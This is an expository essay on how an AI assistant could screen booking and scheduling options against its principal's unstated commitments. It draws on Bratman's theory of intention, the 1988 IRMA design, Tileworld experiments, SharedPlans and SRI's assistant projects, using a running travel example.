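# How an AI assistant can use its principal's existing commitments to rule out options

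## How existing plans limit the options a person considers

When people face a new decision, the plans they have already made rule out many options before they start weighing any. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, built a theory of intention around this observation in the 1980s and called the effect a filter of admissibility. An AI assistant that books, buys or schedules for its principal, the person it acts for, could screen options in the same way. The relevant plans would then be the principal's, and the principal may never have mentioned them.

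Suppose Ana, who lives in Paris, asks her assistant to book her travel to and from a client meeting in Lyon on Thursday, from 10:00 to 13:00. She does not mention that she collects her daughter from school at 17:30, that she has €180 left for travel, or that she promised her colleague Ben that she would take his train on the way out. A train that gets into Paris at 18:00 fits her request as worded but would leave her daughter waiting at school. All three things she left out look like commitments, meaning things that a principal has settled on or that bind her, such as an intention, a standing policy or a promise. A wish for a window seat or a habit of buying coffee at the station is not a commitment.

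Assistants now on sale can turn such an omission into a purchase. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can send emails and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects, had reached the $20-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published the same day, gives watching for apartments within a user's budget and spotting a scheduling conflict as everyday uses. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a payment feature that completes purchases with the user's approval, but this step prevents a bad booking only if the user notices the clash at that moment.

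### Intentions and desires

When Bratman began to write on the subject, one common approach treated an intention as nothing more than a desire and a belief that fit together. On this view, someone who raises an arm to signal for a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. Bratman (1984) replied in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are "planning creatures" who settle questions in advance, sometimes between options that look equally attractive given everything they want and believe. Once made, these decisions organise later conduct in a way that ordinary desires do not. A traveller who likes two hotels equally and chooses one need not want it any more than before, but from then on she looks up the route to that hotel and tells her friends to meet her there.

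Wanting and intending also differ in what counts as irrational. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even if he knew that he could not do both. It would be irrational for him to intend to do both while knowing this.

Bratman also gives the example of someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit together, so the player knows that hitting both is impossible. It still makes sense to try for both, because that raises the chance of hitting one, and a player who then hits the first target by skill hits it intentionally. But the player cannot rationally intend to hit each target, and because the games are identical, there is no reason to say that the player intends to hit one and not the other. Bratman concludes that a person can do something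 intentionally without having intended, in the planning sense, to do it. This matters to anyone inferring another person's plans from their behaviour. For example, someone who holds tentative reservations at two restaurants for the same evening is keeping both options open and may not yet intend to eat at either.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani thinks that a designer can justify giving intentions and mere desires separate places in an artificial agent because they plausibly do different jobs in the agent's reasoning. The designer doesn't have to settle whether intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Cariani describes an objection to that claim, found in Velleman and Ridge, that some complex of beliefs and desires might be an intention even if no single desire is. An assistant working from a human principal's plans likewise has to treat Ana's promise to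 Ben differently from her taste in seats, whatever the two states consist of.

### Partial and stable plans

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons for people to form intentions about the future instead of leaving every decision until the moment of action. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate, both with one another and with their own later activities. Intentions meet these needs as parts of larger plans. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987), which develops the theory at length, treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

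A partial plan fixes a goal or some steps and leaves the rest open. Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. It settles the flight, so his spouse can plan to meet him, but it does not yet settle when he will leave the hotel or how he will get to the airport. He will fill those gaps later with subplans, which are sets of steps that complete part of the larger plan. A person may never fill some gaps in advance. In Cariani's example, a cook intends to buy cheese for Saturday's pasta without planning how many grams to buy.

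Plans also have to be stable. An intention would be useless for coordination if the person reconsidered it every hour, so people normally tend not to reconsider it unless a relevant belief or desire changes. When the time to act comes, the intention normally controls what the person does. For example, someone who plans to take a cab at six, and sees that it is six, at least tries to find one.

A person who learns that a planned action is impossible has to reconsider the intention, while a person who discovers another reason for the action has no cause to. Cases in between are harder. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, though she can still afford them. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment that holds only as long as the view of the situation behind it.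 On that account, the higher price removes any presumption in favour of the theatre. Bratman disagrees, because by then a person has usually made other plans around the first one, and reopening it means reopening some of them too. He accepts that it can therefore be reasonable for someone to carry out an intention that she would reasonably have dropped had she reconsidered it.

### Consistency, coherence and the filter

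The first of Bratman's two demands on a person's plans is consistency. Intentions are weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if such a plan is also consistent with the person's beliefs, so that she could carry out all of it if those beliefs are true. Bratman requires strong consistency, other things being equal.

Suppose Ana were arranging the Lyon trip herself and intended to take a 16:00 train home and collect her daughter at 17:30. These two intentions are consistent on their own, but they conflict given her belief that the journey takes about two hours. Whether a plan is workable can therefore depend on facts that aren't themselves plans, and an assistant with a complete record of Ana's commitments would still miss this conflict if it had the journey time wrong.

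The second demand is means-end coherence. As time passes, a person has to fill in her plan with subplans at least as extensive as she believes it requires at that point. If Ana intends to be in Lyon at 10:00 on Thursday, she can reasonably leave open on Monday how she will get from the station to the client's office. But if the last workable train is about to leave and she still hasn't arranged how to reach Lyon, her plan has become incoherent.

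Because plans need filling in, they create problems to solve, and an option, a course of action that the person could choose, is relevant if it would help to solve one. Because plans need to be consistent, they also make options that conflict with them inadmissible. Bratman shows both effects with the flight home. He intends to fly on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine is relevant because it would take him there, but it is inadmissible because it would make him miss a planned meeting with an old friend. A cab after the meeting and a bus after the meeting are both relevant and admissible. He starts deliberating only after this screening, when he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

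The plan to meet the friend does not help the person choose between the cab and the bus, because both are equally compatible with it. The plan has already limited her choice to those options. Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which shape what it is rational to decide, and he traces their force to how the whole practice of planning helps a person satisfy her rational desires. Filtering options by existing plans can therefore shorten the list but cannot identify the best option. If no options remain, either she must change one of her plans or she has not yet thought of enough means.

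### The 1988 architecture

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's theory into a design for the part of an artificial agent that decides what to do. The design is now known as IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture, although Cariani notes that the name does not seem to appear in the article. Bratman's theory also led to a line of research on belief-desire-intention agents, and it is still in use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a paper on proactive AI systems, calls the theory central and describes an agent with an intention as one that filters its options through that earlier commitment.

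The three could draw on two research traditions, each of which covered half of what an agent has to do. Planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and until shortly before then they had typically assumed that the world would not change during the search. Decision theory dealt with how to weigh options, but it started from a ready-made list. An agent has to both find options and weigh them with limited computing power, which matters because the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will make its assumptions false.

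The design has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, a plan library, and the agent's intentions, structured into plans. The plan library holds recipes, which are beliefs about what actions would achieve what effects. Ana may know how to drive to Lyon without planning to do so. An agent screens its options only against the plans it has adopted.

Reasoning starts with the means-end reasoner, which proposes subplans to complete each partial plan. It may run at any time, and must run once a plan is in danger of becoming incoherent. If Ana's reasoning worked like this, the means-end reasoner would start from her plan to attend the meeting and propose ways to get there, such as various trains and perhaps the car.

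Other options come from the opportunity analyser, which responds to changes in the agent's surroundings. These options need not be means to anything the agent already intends. If Ana learned that a gallery in Lyon was opening an exhibition at 16:00 on Thursday, the analyser would propose going. It also responds to unwelcome changes, so a forecast of heavy snow on Thursday morning could lead it to propose travelling the evening before.

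The compatibility filter then applies a compatibility check to every proposal from either source, testing whether the agent could carry it out together with her existing commitments. The exhibition fails because Ana could not attend the opening and be at the school by 17:30. Leaving the evening before also fails because she has promised to travel with Ben. Options that pass go on to deliberation.

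The filter blocks more options when plans are more detailed. Bratman and colleagues imagine someone who is thinking of spending all her cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, because she could use a credit card. If she decides how to pay for the book too early, she rules out a lunch she could have had. An assistant makes the same mistake on its principal's behalf when it assumes details of a plan that the principal hasn't settled.

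The check has to take little computation compared with deliberation, or the agent saves nothing by running it. Checks this simple make errors, and in their 1988 article Bratman and colleagues describe two kinds. A "leaky" filter sometimes lets through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" filter sometimes blocks compatible ones. In Ana's case, a filter that looked only at clock times would wrongly admit an outbound train other than Ben's. A filter that treated the school run as taking up her whole afternoon would wrongly exclude an early return train that gets her back with time to spare. Bratman and colleagues suggest ways of building such a filter, such as checking for overlaps in time and place, but they list the checking procedure among the design problems still to solve.

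Cariani qualifies how sharply plans narrow deliberation by noting that people also plan for circumstances that may never arise. Someone might plan a bicycle route for the weekend in case it stays dry and a museum visit in case it rains, though she will not do both. A crude filter would reject the second plan because both are for the same afternoon. Bratman's earlier definition of consistency allows such cases, because in *Two Faces of Intention* he counts a conditional intention as realised when its condition fails. On a dry day the museum plan counts as realised, so the two plans are consistent. A compatibility check therefore has to track the conditions attached to each plan.

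An override rule runs alongside the compatibility filter and sends an incompatible option on to deliberation if the option meets certain conditions.

The agent deliberates over the options that have passed the filter or triggered an override. The design does not specify how the agent weighs them; Cariani assumes some calculation of expected value to make the model definite. Whatever the method, the result is a new intention, which joins the agent's existing plans. Once Ana has settled on a particular train home, she has to work out how to get from the client's office to the station in time. If the client then proposes a long lunch after the meeting, the lunch must also fit around that train.

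## Why rule options out instead of weighing them all

A filter that screens options against existing plans will sometimes discard the best one. If Ana's client in Lyon proposed a lunch that could win her a second contract, an agent that kept to her planned train home would never compare the lunch with the train. The 1988 design allows such losses because comparing options takes time. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much that time matters, which may be very little for an assistant running on a large computer.

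### The argument from limited time

In decision theory, an ideal agent would work out at every moment which available action has the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Bratman and colleagues allow that this may be a plausible model of an agent with unlimited computing resources. But a real agent needs time to deliberate. The world may change while it is thinking, and it can't spend that time on anything else.

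A simple inequality shows when a filter is worth having. Suppose an agent faces n options, and weighing one of them takes time c, while checking one against existing plans takes time f. If k options pass the check, the agent spends nf + kc instead of nc. But there is also a chance p that the filter throws out an option better than the one the agent ends up with, at an average loss of L, measured in the same units of time. The filter pays if

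(n − k)c − nf > pL

An agent with 20 options might need a minute to weigh each one and three seconds to check it against its principal's commitments. If four options pass, filtering takes one minute and saves 16 minutes of weighing, a net saving of 15 minutes. If filtering discards a better option one time in ten, and the average loss is equivalent to an hour, the expected loss is six minutes, so the agent comes out nine minutes ahead. If a faster machine did both jobs 60 times as quickly, the net saving would shrink to 15 seconds while the expected loss would still be six minutes, so the agent would do better to weigh everything.

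Bratman and colleagues use the example of Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to argue that accepting a worse result can be reasonable. Rosie brings a picture tube to replace the one in a broken display and, on arriving, finds a spare of a slightly different kind. Suppose the spare is slightly better, and Rosie would have chosen it after deliberating. If deliberating would have kept Rosie from important work elsewhere, fitting the tube it brought was still the better course, and the worse result doesn't count against the robot's design. But if the comparison would have been quick and easy, ignoring the spare was a mistake.

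No design can avoid every such mistake. An agent that reopened a decision only when this led to a worthwhile change would need to know in advance how its deliberation would turn out. Bratman and colleagues point out that its designer could then simply make it adopt the new option straight away. One bad result is therefore weak evidence against a filter. Better evidence is how well an agent using the filter does over many decisions, which a simulation can measure.

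### The Tileworld experiments

Martha Pollack, who had worked on the 1988 design, and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for this purpose and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a square grid, never diagonally, and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is a group of adjacent cells, and the agent earns the hole's score by covering every cell with a tile. Obstacles block both the agent and the tiles, and new holes appear as the agent works. As Cariani notes, Pollack and Ringuette meant the simulation as an abstract version of an office robot's job of delivering messages to people.

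The agent can deliberate about holes in two ways. The simpler is to go for the highest score. The other uses an estimate that Pollack and Ringuette call likely value:

LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ)]

Here h is the hole, a is the agent, and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The result is roughly points per step. The distance from the hole to each tile counts double, presumably because the agent has to go to the tile and bring it back.

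Since the agent works on one hole at a time, going after a new hole conflicts with filling the current one, and the filter blocks it by default. The new hole gets through to deliberation only if

score(new hole) − score(current hole) > v

where v is a threshold that the experimenter sets. This test is cheap because it uses only the scores, which the agent knows without any work, and ignores the distances.

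Suppose an agent is heading for a 60-point hole four steps away, and the two tiles it needs are three and five steps from the hole. Counting each tile's distance twice, the hole's likely value is 60 / (4 + 6 + 10) = 3. A 90-point hole then appears eight steps away, with its three tiles five, five and six steps from it, so its likely value is 90 / (8 + 10 + 10 + 12) = 2.25. The new hole's score is 30 points higher. If the agent's threshold for deliberating is a difference of 20 points, it stops to compare the holes and then carries on, wasting time. With a threshold of 40, it carries on without stopping. But if the new hole's tiles were one, two and two steps from it, its likely value would be 90 / (8 + 2 + 4 + 4) = 5, and the agent with the higher threshold would pass up the better option.

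Pollack and Ringuette also allowed negative thresholds, which let the agent deliberate about holes worth less than its current one. This can make sense if those holes are much closer. With a threshold of minus infinity, the agent deliberates about every new hole. In their experiments, filtering lowered the agent's score when the world changed slowly and brought no net benefit when it changed fast.

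The grid itself may have been part of the problem. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack writes that the original version left the agent with very little to deliberate about, because every goal was of the same kind and a filled hole earned the same score however the agent filled it. She and her colleagues therefore extended it so that the agent had to keep itself supplied with fuel and could stockpile tiles. Tiles and holes had shapes, and a matching tile earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burned fuel faster. One plan for filling a hole could now be better than another, and the agent had to do some work to find the better one.

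The main experiment in this larger world combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. The least committed agent always interrupted what it was doing to weigh the changes it noticed, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its current plan. Pollack ran 51 trials of each combination, each long enough for the agent to move 80,000 steps.

More committed agents generally did better. The gap between the most and the least committed was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates of change. In the slowest world, the agent could sometimes complete every task, so scores varied too much to show a clear difference. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. The effect of commitment levelled off at both the high and low ends.

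Between the extremes, the value of commitment rose with the rate of change, peaked, and then fell, though it never became negative. Pollack explains the curve by two opposing effects that both grow as the world changes faster. The agent has more options and less time to weigh them, so filtering helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of the tasks on offer, so each success matters more, and so does each missed opportunity.

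The most likely reason filtering helped here and not in 1990 is that deliberation took more work. Weighing a hole on the original grid meant calculating one short fraction, so a filter could save little effort. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's own remark that a separate filter may be redundant "if deliberation is extremely simple". But the larger grid also changed the goals, the rewards and the way of moving tiles, and the later experiment did not vary the work of deliberation on its own.

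David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld for *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). One of their agents reconsidered at every tick of the clock, one after a fixed number of ticks, and one only after carrying out its current intention. By Cariani's account, the last of these did better in slow worlds, because it wasted no time reopening decisions, and the one that reconsidered at every tick did best in very fast worlds. Pollack reports replicating their finding that filtering works, but commitment only stopped helping in her fastest world, while it did harm in theirs. The results for slow worlds differ more. Filtering hurt in the 1990 study, commitment helped in the 1991 study, and it made no significant difference in the slowest world of Pollack's later study.

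Martijn Schut and colleagues later tried a rule for estimating whether deliberating is worthwhile. The agent divides its average distance from all locations on the grid by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is larger than its distance from the hole it is heading for. If its hole is six steps away and the average distance is ten, the agent keeps its plan after one new hole (10 is more than 6) and deliberates again after two (5 is less than 6). Cariani objects that the rule ignores what the holes are worth and how close the new ones are.

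Cariani also has doubts about the earlier rules. An agent that reconsiders at fixed times does so regardless of what has changed in the meantime. The score threshold does respond to changes, but it is specific to one task. It could also lead an agent to choose badly if the agent wanted to reach a certain total as soon as possible, because a small hole nearby might then be the better target.

Ana's trip resembles the slower worlds in these experiments, because the timetable and the school's hours will hardly change in the seconds an assistant needs to compare every train on Thursday. Results were least consistent in those worlds, so Tileworld gives little reason to expect that a filter would help her assistant by saving time.

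### When computing power is ample

Cariani argues that in most planning, computing power is too limited to weigh every option. Someone deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, or how to finish a half-written script, faces an open-ended range of possibilities that computation can't cover. Cariani accepts that ruling options out before weighing the rest is unnecessary where computing power is effectively unlimited for the task. An assistant that can compare every train in seconds, for example, might not need to rule any out first. It could put a value on everything Ana cares about, including the school run and the promise to Ben, and choose the train with the highest total.

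The argument that ruling options out saves computation is stronger for an assistant planning a birthday party than for one booking a train. When there are only a few dozen options, a filter needs some other justification.

Ana may have already settled some of the questions the assistant would weigh. The traveller in the earlier example liked two hotels equally and picked one. An assistant that scored both hotels by her tastes would find a tie, and it might then move her booking to save €1. The scores would leave out her choice, because choosing a hotel didn't change her tastes. The assistant could add a fixed bonus for whatever she has already chosen, but enough small advantages elsewhere would outweigh it, and the assistant would then undo her choice without asking. This argument is good where the matter is hers to decide and she has decided it, but weaker if she relied on information that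 is now out of date. It also allows the assistant to compare the options, provided it doesn't act on the result by itself.

The assistant also doesn't know all of Ana's reasons. Suppose it finds her promise to Ben in an old message. She may have made it because Ben is nervous about the meeting, or because they need the two hours to finish their slides. To put a value on the promise, the assistant would have to guess at such reasons, and more computing power wouldn't supply them. If it treats the promise as fixed, it can use her judgment without reconstructing it. This argument weakens as the assistant learns more about her. Ignorance also makes the filter less reliable, because an assistant that doesn't know why Ana made the promise can't tell when she would be glad to be released from it. The assistant therefore has reason not to overrule her commitments, but also to doubt that each one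 rules out as much as it appears to.

Other people rely on Ana's plans too. Bratman and colleagues mention that plans supply assumptions for further reasoning. Someone who plans to attend a meeting can usually think about the rest of her day assuming she will be there. Ben can do the same with Ana's plan to take his train, and may have arranged his morning around it. An assistant that knew this could include the harm to Ben in its calculation. But if Ben learns that the assistant will move Ana to another train whenever it calculates that switching is better, he can't count on her company even on days when it leaves her booking alone.

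This last argument seems the best of the three for promises and appointments, because it would still apply if the assistant knew all of Ana's reasons. It is much weaker for her €180 travel budget, which perhaps nobody else has planned around.

If these arguments are right, the filter serves a different purpose in an assistant than it did in 1988. It limits what the assistant may do on its own authority but needn't limit what the assistant considers. Ana's assistant could compare 50 trains, including those that would make her break her promise, and still book only a train that lets her keep it.

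### Pricing an option against the existing plan

Existing plans can also enter the weighing itself. John Horty and Pollack worked out how in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001). Standard theories of rational choice evaluate each option in isolation, whereas Horty and Pollack evaluate it against what the agent already plans to do. The price of an option is then what it adds to the cost of the existing plan:

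cost in context = cost of the combined plan − cost of the existing plan

Suppose Ana is going from Paris to Lyon and back by train, which costs €110. While there, she could take a €15 taxi ride to fetch fabric samples that are worth €40 to her. A separate trip for the samples would cost €125, so it wouldn't be worth making. But because she is already going to Lyon, fetching them raises the cost of her plan by only €15, from €110 to €125, so she should fetch them.

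The saving comes from merging two return journeys into one. According to Cox and Durfee (2002), in *Discovering and Exploiting Synergy Between Hierarchical Planning Agents*, Horty and Pollack use Yang's earlier definition of merging. A single step can replace a group of steps if it needs nothing the group didn't need, achieves everything the group achieved, and costs less. One return journey meets all these conditions. Cox and Durfee, who look for such overlaps between the plans of several agents, warn that the search can take more effort than it saves, so the amount of computing matters here as well.

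An existing plan can also make an option more expensive. Suppose the later train, which reaches Paris at 18:00, is €25 cheaper, but Ana would have to pay a babysitter €45 to collect her daughter. Taking that train would cost her €20 more overall. If the babysitter charged only €20, the later train would save her €5, and an assistant that compared only prices would book it, even though Ana had already decided to collect her daughter herself.

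This babysitter calculation uses the method for something it wasn't meant to do. Horty and Pollack evaluate a new option against the agent's current intentions, so the subtraction makes sense only while those intentions stay fixed. By bringing in a babysitter, the assistant has replaced part of Ana's plan. Evaluating options in context therefore can't take over the filter's job, but it can rank the options that remain, which the filter can't do. *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) likewise lists managing commitments and assessing alternatives as separate tasks for an agent with existing plans.

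### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges the order in which Bratman's theory arranges a person's thinking. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that doing so switches a person from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. It argues against both claims by drawing on reinforcement learning, a computational approach in which agents learn what actions are worth from differences between expected and actual outcomes.

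In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then use this model to simulate sequences of actions before it acts, and decide based on the outcomes. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* identifies planning with this simulation. If that is right, deliberation is part of planning, and an intention comes no earlier than the planning. The agent also chooses means and ends together, because it calculates an option's value by simulating the steps that lead to the outcome.

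The supporting evidence comes from tasks in which a person's first choice affects, with some probability, which options come next. People's first choices depend on the later rewards and on the chance of reaching them. This shows that people look ahead before they choose, which Bratman can accept. Ana may well have pictured the journey and the school run before she agreed to go to Lyon. The filter applies later, when a decision she made on Monday limits what she considers on Wednesday, and these tasks don't obviously test that. The objection is more damaging to a design that fixes an end for good and only then looks for means, since the end may not be worth what the means require.

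Ana's assistant could run the check by simulation. If it simulated her taking the train that reaches Paris at 18:00, it would find that her daughter is left waiting. But to choose a train by simulation alone, it would also need to know how bad that outcome is for Ana compared with paying a higher fare, and she has never told it.

### How people narrow their options

People don't simulate every possibility either. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people think through only a few candidates, which come to mind because they have been good in the past. To show why this could be efficient, they simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Recalling an action's past value took no time, working out its present value took one unit, and performing it took 25, so an agent could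 act 41 times if it relied on memory alone but only once if it evaluated every action. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, agents did best by considering between two and 12 actions. Evaluating everything was never the best policy, although it came closer when there were only about 20 possible actions and each took a long time to perform, which is more like a choice among a few trains.

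The researchers then ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to choose a dinner without seeds, moist food or much chewing. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. Participants rated 66% of these dishes above the midpoint for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% above the midpoint for how well they suited the situation. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence that general liking had the most influence on which dishes came to mind. Participants listed the dishes from memory, so the lists may be incomplete.

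These results support the idea that people screen options before weighing them, but the screening is based on how good an option has usually been rather than, as in Bratman's account, on whether it fits existing plans. An option can pass that test and still clash with the person's plans for the day. An assistant that drew up its shortlist from Ana's past bookings would have the same weakness. If she usually comes home from Lyon on an evening train, that train would head the list even on a day when she has to be at the school by 17:30.

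## Using another person's plans as the filter

Bratman's filter applies to the intentions of a single agent. Ana's plans would be inconsistent if she booked the train that reaches Paris at 18:00, too late for the school run. If her assistant books the same train for her, both of their plans may still be consistent, because Ana intends to be at the school and the assistant intends to buy a ticket.

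The assistant needs its own intention not to spoil Ana's plans, so that a booking that conflicts with them also conflicts with something the assistant is committed to. Knowing about the school run isn't enough, since a burglar who learns that a family plans to be away for the weekend can use that knowledge against them. The assistant also can't copy Ana's intentions, because it can't collect her daughter.

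### Meshing subplans

In 1992, Bratman took up the related question of what it takes for people to act together. According to *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), he set three conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity: the participants respond to one another's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting one another in it. He argued that the first two conditions also require each participant to intend that their subplans mesh, meaning that they can carry out all of them together.

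Grosz and Kraus use the example of Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Each can work out the details of their own dish without knowing the other's recipe. But if they have only one lasagna pan and Kate is thinking of making spinach squares, which need the same pan, her plan conflicts with Dan's, even though each would work on its own.

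Kate intends that their subplans mesh, so she has a reason to give up the spinach squares even if they fit everything else she means to do that evening. An assistant needs a similar reason to give up a train. But the assistant does most of the adjusting, since Ana doesn't have to fit her life around its plans.

### Intending to and intending that

The philosopher John Searle argued that collective action requires a special attitude, the "we-intention", in addition to each individual's intentions. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans model doesn't use this attitude. It builds a group's plan from the beliefs and intentions of its individual members. This makes an assistant easier to design, because the designer can specify its intentions without also specifying a state of mind it shares with Ana.

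The model has two main kinds of intention. An agent can intend to do only its own actions, and only those it believes it can do. This commits the agent to working out how to do the action and eventually doing it. An agent can also intend that something be the case, even if this depends on someone else. For example, Dan intends to make the lasagna, and Kate intends that Dan be able to make it. Kate won't work out how Dan should whip the egg whites for the dessert, but she will avoid taking the mixer when he needs it or asking him to plant the vegetable garden at the same time.

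Both kinds of intention rule out others that conflict with them. Leaving out the times and constraints that Grosz and Kraus attach to each term, their axiom amounts to this:

Bel(G, Conf(α, β)) → not [Int(G, α) and Int(G, β)]

G is an agent, and α and β are each either an action of G's or a state of affairs. If G believes that α and β conflict, G can't intend both. Two actions conflict if G can't do both. Two states of affairs conflict if they can't both hold. For example, a pan can't be clean and empty while it is full of lasagna. An action conflicts with a state of affairs if doing the action would prevent that state of affairs. This last kind of conflict matters most for an assistant.

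Grosz and Kraus offer the model as a specification for agent designers and don't expect a program to run it directly. On this reading, software intends that Ana be able to do something if it stores that condition, rejects actions it believes would defeat the condition, and keeps doing so until something cancels it.

### How the intention bars a booking

Suppose the assistant intends that Ana's trip succeed, which requires her to be at the client's office in Lyon at 10:00 on Thursday. It finds a cheap train that reaches Lyon at 10:20.

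1. The assistant already intends that Ana be at the office at 10:00.
2. It considers booking the cheap train for her. Grosz and Kraus call this a potential intention, one that the agent is thinking of adopting but hasn't yet compared with its others.
3. It believes that Ana will travel on whatever train it books, and that a train arriving at 10:20 can't get her to the office by 10:00. It therefore believes that the booking conflicts with its existing intention.
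4. Under the axiom it can't hold both intentions. As long as it keeps the first, it has to drop the booking, however low the fare.

The third step depends on the assistant's prediction that Ana will use the ticket she has. If the assistant expected her to exchange it for an earlier one, it would find no conflict.

The same reasoning doesn't rule out the train home that arrives at 18:00. Ana would attend her meeting and get back to Paris, so the trip would succeed. The reasoning also doesn't ensure that she keeps her promise to Ben, because any train that reaches Lyon early enough for the meeting would do.

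Grosz and Kraus found the same gap in their own example. Kate's intention that she and Dan make dinner doesn't stop her from taking the pan Dan needs for the lasagna, because he could make spaghetti instead and they would still have dinner. Their definition of a shared plan therefore also requires each member to intend that the others be able to do the parts they have taken on. Kate must intend that Dan be able to make the lasagna, in addition to intending that they make dinner.

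Ana's assistant must also intend that she be able to travel out with Ben, that she stay within her €180, and that she be able to collect her daughter. The last intention goes beyond SharedPlans because the school run isn't part of the trip. Kate's intentions cover Dan's share of the dinner, but she has no particular duty to protect his plan to watch the evening news. Grosz and Kraus leave Dan to decide whether to watch it or work on the cake. An assistant that protected Ana's plans only as far as Kate protects Dan's would still book the 18:00 train.

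### Not obstructing a plan and advancing it

In SharedPlans, an intention that something be the case also leads an agent to consider helping. If Kate doubts that Dan will be able to make the main course, and believes that she could remove the obstacle by picking up his child from child care, she will consider doing so. She will also consider phoning Jon, who could pick up the child instead. Another axiom covers help that saves effort. While Dan is chopping onions for his sauce, he might consider chopping an extra one for Kate, if this would save him enough effort in getting the dinner made to be worth the trouble. In each case, the agent then has to check the idea against its other intentions.

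The axiom against conflicting intentions is separate from these helping axioms, so a designer can include it without them. An assistant with only the conflict axiom would refuse to book the 18:00 train but do nothing else about the school run, such as reminding Ana to leave the client's office on time, warning her of a delay on the line, or looking for a babysitter. It would obstruct none of the plans it knew about, but it would advance only the trip she had asked it to arrange.

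An assistant can also advance one plan by obstructing another. An assistant that considered only Ana's travel budget would book the later train because the fare is lower.

An assistant can also avoid obstructing 100 commitments at once, in the worst case by booking nothing and telling Ana why. But it can't actively advance all 100, because helping takes time, money and often some of Ana's attention. It has to choose which ones to advance, so it needs some way to compare the benefits of helping with what it would take.

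In *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) give such a method for cases where one agent knows only part of another's plan. In their example, Alice is making the main course and Bob the appetiser when Alice discovers that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. She doesn't know what Bob is making, and her own dish may spoil if she goes to find him. Kamar and colleagues represent her beliefs as a tree. Some branches show the steps of a recipe, while others show alternative recipes, each with a probability. Bob has a 70% chance of making mushroom puffs and a 30% chance of making one of two salads.

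Suppose that an appetiser everyone can eat is worth ten points, that Bob can easily switch recipes, and that going to find him carries a 20% risk of ruining a main course worth 20 points. With a 70% chance of mushrooms, warning him gains seven points on average (0.7 × 10) and loses four (0.2 × 20), so Alice should go. If the chance were only 30%, the warning would gain three points, and she should stay at the stove.

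Kamar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game, varying how much an agent gave up by helping and how much the agents knew about the world and one another. In every condition, agents that weighed the benefits of helping against the drawbacks did better than agents that followed fixed rules for when to help. This is good evidence for deciding whether to help by calculation, at least among software agents that share a measure of success. The result doesn't apply to the filter, which is meant to rule out options that conflict with the school run, however much they would save.

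### The assistants built at SRI

In the 2000s, researchers at SRI International, a California research institute, and their collaborators applied the belief-desire-intention approach to assistants for office workers. In *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005) proposed a design in which the user delegates tasks, which may conflict or be impossible, and gives "advice", meaning guidance and preferences about how the agent should carry out and manage those tasks. A single mechanism handles both the adoption of new goals and the revision of existing commitments. Combining them makes sense because an existing commitment may be the only thing that makes a new task impossible.

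Such an agent has enough information to notice a clash between two of Ana's requests. If she had asked it to get her back to Paris by 17:00 and then asked for a ticket to the 16:00 exhibition opening in Lyon, it would have a record of both tasks. It would have a record of the school run only if she had mentioned it in a task or a piece of advice. The design therefore covers only commitments that reach the agent through delegation, so it misses the three that Ana left out of her request.

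The Project Execution Assistant (PExA), which Martha Pollack and its other developers described in 2007, had access to the user's calendar and e-mail server and to a to-do list with deadlines and priorities. It also had a model of the user's preferences, some of which it learned from the schedules the user picked. It accepted standing advice, such as an instruction to ask before scheduling any meeting after five o'clock.

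PExA checked new requests against some of these commitments. In the developers' main example, a manager, Helen, asks PExA to register her for a conference. It warns her that she doesn't have enough money left for the trip and suggests cancelling another trip, putting off buying a laptop, or applying for a travel grant. Helen chooses the grant. This is close to what Ana would want for her €180, because the system finds a conflict with a budget the user didn't mention and lets her decide how to resolve it.

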